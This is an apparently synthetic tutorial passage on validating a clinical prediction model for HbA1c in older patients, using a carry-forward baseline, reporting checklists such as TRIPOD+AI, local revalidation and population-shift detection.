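A model uses 20 inputs, including a patient's current HbA1c, to predict their HbA1c one year ahead. The developer built it on data from adults aged 40 to 65. A geriatric ward tests it on 1,600 people over 75 whose HbA1c was measured twice, a year apart.

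Before running the model, the evaluator writes down the same limits as for the earlier HbA1c model: a mean absolute error (MAE) of at most 0.60 percentage points and a gap below 0.05. The ward's doctors add that a model should beat the best simple baseline by at least 0.05 points, because a smaller advantage wouldn't change how they treat patients. The best baseline turns out to be carry-forward.

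| | Adults 40–65 | People over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's MAE | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Carry-forward's MAE | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Model's advantage | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Model's skill | 11% | 2% |

The model easily meets the first two limits. If its absolute errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the estimate for younger adults is nearly exact, the 95% interval is 0.43 to 0.47 for the MAE in older people and 0.01 to 0.05 for the gap. The model also passes the equivalence test with a margin of 0.05, so an evaluator who stopped here would approve it.

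But the model's advantage over carry-forward has fallen by 80%, from 0.05 to 0.01. Three quarters of that loss comes from the rise in the model's error and the rest from the fall in carry-forward's. The paired 95% interval for the remaining advantage is −0.01 to 0.03. It includes zero, so the model may be no better than carry-forward. It also excludes 0.05, so any advantage is too small to matter to the ward's doctors, and testing more patients wouldn't change the decision.

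Among the older patients, shuffling today's HbA1c raises the model's error from 0.45 to 0.85, while shuffling the other 19 inputs together raises it only to 0.46. If shuffling these 19 also changes the predictions by only 0.1 points on average, the model is little more than today's HbA1c with small adjustments.

Over the year, HbA1c rose or fell by a point or more in 160 patients, a tenth of the total. These are the patients the doctors most want to know about. The model's average error for them was 1.28 points, compared with 1.30 for carry-forward. For the other 1,440 patients, the average errors were 0.36 and 0.37. The model therefore predicted almost none of the large changes.

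The evaluator also looks at the 160 patients for whom the model predicted the largest changes. Suppose 22 of them changed by a point or more. A random sample of 160 patients would include 16 such patients on average.

The predictions are also 0.02 points too low on average, and correcting that would make practically no difference.

The ward should not use the model for people over 75. Instead, the ward can assume that HbA1c will stay the same, which needs no software, though this rule is just as poor as the model for the 160 patients whose HbA1c changed. Repeating the blood test sooner would probably help those patients more than either prediction.

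### Crossing the gap with skill

The table below gives the usual decision for each combination of gap and skill. Skill is high if the whole interval for the model's advantage lies above the smallest worthwhile advantage, and low if the whole interval lies below it.

| | High skill over the best baseline | Low skill over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Use the model in this group | Use the simpler rule; retrain only if a refitted model beats it |
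| Large gap | Limited use; recalibrate or retrain | Use the simpler rule; retrain on patients from this group before any use |

If the interval includes the smallest worthwhile advantage, the ward needs more data. With 100 patients instead of 1,600, the interval for the HbA1c model's advantage would have been about −0.07 to 0.09. That range includes values at which the model is clearly worse than carry-forward and values at which it is clearly better.

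The table applies only if the model's error is within the ward's limit. A model with an MAE of 0.80 is too inaccurate for this ward even if the best baseline has an MAE of 1.20.

GluForecast belongs in the top left cell for the new people in its test, because its error hardly rose and its skill was 24% in both groups. With such a result, a model can be used only in patients like those in the test. A ward with many dialysis patients would have to test the model on them separately.

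A model with a large gap and high skill is easy to misjudge because it has visibly got worse. In the earlier invented example with the portable glucose meter, the two-input model's error rose from 6.0 to 8.2 mg/dL, but the next best model's error was 10.0 mg/dL. Rejecting the better model because of its gap would harm patients. Limited use could mean using it only for decisions that can tolerate an error of 8 mg/dL, or only in patients for whom it still predicts well.

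The blood-pressure model trained on intensive-care patients belongs in the top-right cell for surgical patients and in the bottom-right cell for three of the outside datasets.

Whether to use the model at all therefore depends on its skill. The gap is more useful for working out what has gone wrong and whether anyone can fix it.

### Recalibration, retraining and more data

The easiest repair is recalibration, in which the evaluator shifts all the predictions up or down, stretches or compresses them, or does both. This means estimating only one or two numbers, so it takes fewer patients than retraining. Recalibration works when the errors follow a simple pattern, as with the American model for high blood pressure that overestimated risk in Norway. It can't help the HbA1c model much if that model's adjustments to today's value are mostly wrong for older people.

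Retraining re-estimates the weights from patients in the new group. To find out whether this would help, the ward could refit the model on 800 of its 1,600 patients and test it on the other 800. If the error fell to 0.40, the 19 other inputs would be useful in older people, and the problem would be the original weights. If the error stayed at 0.45, those inputs would probably add little to today's HbA1c, at least for this type of model. The developer would then need different information, such as planned changes in treatment.

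If a model performs poorly even in patients like those it was built on, Azizmalayeri and colleagues want the cause thoroughly investigated before anyone uses the model, including the hospitals that built it.

The ward has to test any repaired model on other patients.

### Justified and unjustified claims

A developer could describe the HbA1c results like this:

> The model generalises to people over 75. It predicts HbA1c a year ahead from 20 clinical inputs, and its error is only 0.03 points higher than in younger adults.

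Both numbers are correct, but the claim is unjustified. A reader will assume that the 20 inputs produce the accuracy and that the model is worth using in older people. The results support a longer and less flattering statement:

> In 1,600 people over 75 at one hospital, the model's mean absolute error was 0.45 points, compared with 0.42 in new patients aged 40 to 65. Assuming no change in HbA1c gave an error of 0.46 in the same older patients. The model's advantage of 0.01 points (95% interval −0.01 to 0.03) is below the 0.05 minimum that doctors had set in advance as worthwhile. The model's accuracy came almost entirely from patients' current HbA1c. These results do not support using the model in this group.

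It would be equally wrong to claim that the model fails in older people because of their age, or that the other 19 inputs are useless for them. The ward's patients may differ from the development population in ways other than age, and nobody has yet refitted the model.

### What the report should contain

Readers need enough detail to reach the verdict themselves. The best-known reporting checklist is TRIPOD+AI, which replaced a 2015 version written mainly for regression models. Collins, Moons and colleagues developed its 27 items through two survey rounds, the second with 200 respondents from 27 countries, and a consensus meeting (*TRIPOD+AI statement*, 2024).

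*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a related tool for judging a study rather than writing one up. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how evaluators tested it. The table compares the contents of a good report with TRIPOD+AI's main checklist and PROBAST+AI's questions on testing.

| Content of the report | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intended patients, and how the test patients differ from the development population | Items 3b, 16 and 20c | Question 1.3 and the ratings of applicability |
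| Number of patients, and why it is enough | Items 10 and 21 | Question 4.2 |
| Evidence that no patient is in both training and test data | Partly (item 12a) | Question 4.5 |
| Groups, limits and baselines chosen in advance | Partly (items 18c and 18d, on protocol and registration) | No question |
| Error and calibration in each group, with intervals | Items 12e and 23a | Question 4.7, which doesn't mention groups |
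| The best one-input baseline, tested on the same patients | No item | No question |
| How far the predictions depend on each important input | No item | No question |
| Results for patients whose condition changes | No specific item | No question |
| Any recalibration or retraining, and the results afterwards | Items 12f and 24 | Covered by the questions on development |

TRIPOD+AI covers subgroups fairly thoroughly. Under item 23a, researchers report performance with confidence intervals for any key subgroups, such as sociodemographic groups. Other items cover known health inequalities, whether staff assessed outcomes consistently across sociodemographic groups, and any updating of the model for particular groups. Under item 20c, researchers compare the test patients with the development population. For the HbA1c test, this comparison would show that every test patient was older than anyone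 in the developer's records.

PROBAST+AI deals with fairness mainly through questions about the data, such as whether the patients are representative and whether staff measured inputs and outcomes similarly for everyone. None of its 34 questions, as worded, is about results in separate subgroups.

Both documents cover comparisons between models, but neither requires a baseline. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers refer to existing models and, if they compared several models, explain how. Assessors using PROBAST+AI begin by stating the purpose of their assessment, which includes naming a comparator model. Question 4.7 gives net benefit as an example of a suitable measure, but evaluators can calculate it without comparing the model with a one-input rule.

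The developer of the HbA1c model could therefore leave out carry-forward, report errors of 0.42 and 0.45 with their intervals, and satisfy every item in TRIPOD+AI. Moons and colleagues use "risk of bias" to mean systematic error in the estimate of performance. An assessor using PROBAST+AI could rightly rate that risk as low, because 0.45 is a sound estimate of the model's error. The low rating would not mean that the model predicts well.

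This isn't really a fault in either document. TRIPOD+AI sets a minimum for reporting, and its developers stress that it doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. But journals and hospitals shouldn't treat a completed checklist, or a score based on it, as evidence that a model is useful. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) presents a system for scoring how completely studies follow the checklist, so that researchers can compare fields. A study could get full marks without mentioning a baseline. An editor could fix most of this by asking for a baseline row in the results table.

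The report should also describe failures in as much detail as successes. In their guide to evaluating models, Collins and colleagues want researchers to identify the settings and groups in which a model predicts less well. They cite a test of QRISK2 that found slight miscalibration in older people. A doctor who treats mostly older patients would need to know about this even if the model performed well overall.

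Neither document is law. Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators use PROBAST+AI when reviewing medical software, though they describe the use of prediction models as largely unregulated. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe US and European rules that classify machine-learning software intended for patient care as a medical device and require its manufacturer to keep monitoring it after it reaches the market. Such rules change, so a manufacturer has to check the official texts in force at the time of its application to find out what evidence on patient subgroups it must submit and when each duty takes effect.

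### Repeating the validation at each hospital

Approval is based on data from past patients, usually from other hospitals. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that a single external validation is a poor basis for trusting a model in a new hospital. They propose recurring local validation instead, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and regularly while using it.

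Their argument is partly practical. Evaluators often pick an external dataset because it is available, not because its patients resemble those the model is for. Companies then sell the model to hospitals in many regions, and a handful of datasets cannot represent them all.

Youssef and colleagues also point out that many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests staff order. If a model for hospital readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to investigate how that was possible, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ.

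The main example is Epic's first sepsis model. Epic reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64, though part of the drop may come from which predictions the evaluators counted. Epic announced that it would adapt the next version to each site's patients.

Youssef and colleagues propose that a hospital first test the model on its past records. The hospital would then run the model in the background ("silent mode") and use the results to adjust it before doctors rely on it. They cite a general model of deterioration that researchers adapted to Covid-19 with a small amount of data from the first weeks of the pandemic.

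That speed was possible because patients with Covid-19 deteriorate within days. The HbA1c model predicts a year ahead, so a silent phase would last more than a year, and the patients or their treatment could change in the meantime.

A small clinic with 100 suitable patients a year can estimate the HbA1c model's advantage only to within about 0.08 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. It has to rely partly on results from elsewhere, ideally from enough hospitals to show how much performance varies between them. Youssef and colleagues go too far, at least for such clinics, when they suggest that external validation may not be necessary.

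Collins and colleagues take a more moderate position. They want a separate validation for each population in which doctors will use the model, followed by periodic checks. They also think each good result makes success in an untested setting more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Local validation can still mislead if it doesn't compare the model with a simple baseline. The geriatric ward tested the HbA1c model on its own patients, as Youssef and colleagues recommend. If it had measured only the error and the performance gap, it would have approved a model that was no better than using each patient's last blood test as the prediction.

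### Flagging unfamiliar patients

Some hospitals may want to keep a model but withhold its predictions for unfamiliar patients, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommended for two of the Dutch hospitals they studied.

They acknowledge that no clear cutoff separates familiar patients from unfamiliar ones. Their cutoff would flag about one in ten patients even at a hospital whose patients matched the development population exactly. A higher cutoff would flag fewer of these patients but miss more of those for whom the model predicts badly. They also warn that the autoencoder that scores the patients may work poorly if it is trained on few patients or very varied ones. It needs a separate set of patients from those used to build the prediction model.

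Flagging makes sense when unfamiliar patients are rare. On the geriatric ward, every patient is older than anyone in the development population, so software that withheld predictions for unfamiliar patients would be safe but pointless. Where only a few patients are flagged, doctors still need a basis for decisions about them. The simplest substitute is the best one-input rule, provided that the evaluator has tested it in such patients.

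### Detecting a change in the population

The mix of patients at a hospital can change without any one patient looking unusual. If a hospital that used to see equal numbers of men and women starts to see mostly men, each man still resembles many patients in the development population. A tool that checks patients one at a time will miss the change, so the hospital has to compare its patients as a group with the development population.

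Koch and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on 130,486 retinal images. They first trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Its sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral that it detected, ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, though the lowest figure is uncertain because it comes from only 261 test images. A change in the mix of patients could therefore alter how many cases the network misses.

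They then simulated such changes and measured how often each method detected them. The best method trains a classifier to tell new images from old ones, much like a membership model.

| Change in the images | Approximate number needed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality worse than any in the original data | 150 from each population | 100% |
| Different mix of image quality | 1,000 from each population | 100% |
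| More patients with other illnesses | 1,000 from each population | 100% |
| Different mix of men and women | More than 30,000 | 79% |

The detection rate fell when Koch and colleagues made the change in image quality milder. A hospital whose patient mix changes gradually will therefore probably wait longer for a warning than these figures suggest.

How easily the method detected a change had little to do with whether the change harmed the network's performance. A change in the mix of men and women was by far the hardest to detect, but missing it would have done little harm because the network's sensitivity was 0.66 in both sexes. The method easily detected an increase in patients with other illnesses, but sensitivity was higher in those patients (0.82) than in the rest (0.58). The network also gave them slightly more false alarms. A warning from such a tool is therefore a reason to check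 the model's performance, but it isn't evidence that performance has fallen.

Repeated testing also makes a false warning more likely. In the simulations, each method's false warning rate was about equal to its significance level. A hospital that runs a test at the 5% level every month, on new patients each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false warning in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). A stricter level would lower that chance, but the hospital would then need more patients to detect a real change.

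These tools examine only the inputs, so they can't detect a new treatment that changes outcomes for the same kind of patient. To detect that, the hospital has to keep collecting outcomes and should calculate the baseline's error whenever it calculates the model's. Suppose a clinic uses the HbA1c model for adults aged 40 to 65, and better treatment makes their HbA1c steadier. Carry-forward's error could fall from 0.47 to 0.42 while the model's stays at 0.42. A chart of the model's error alone would be flat, even though the clinic would no longer have any reason to use the model.
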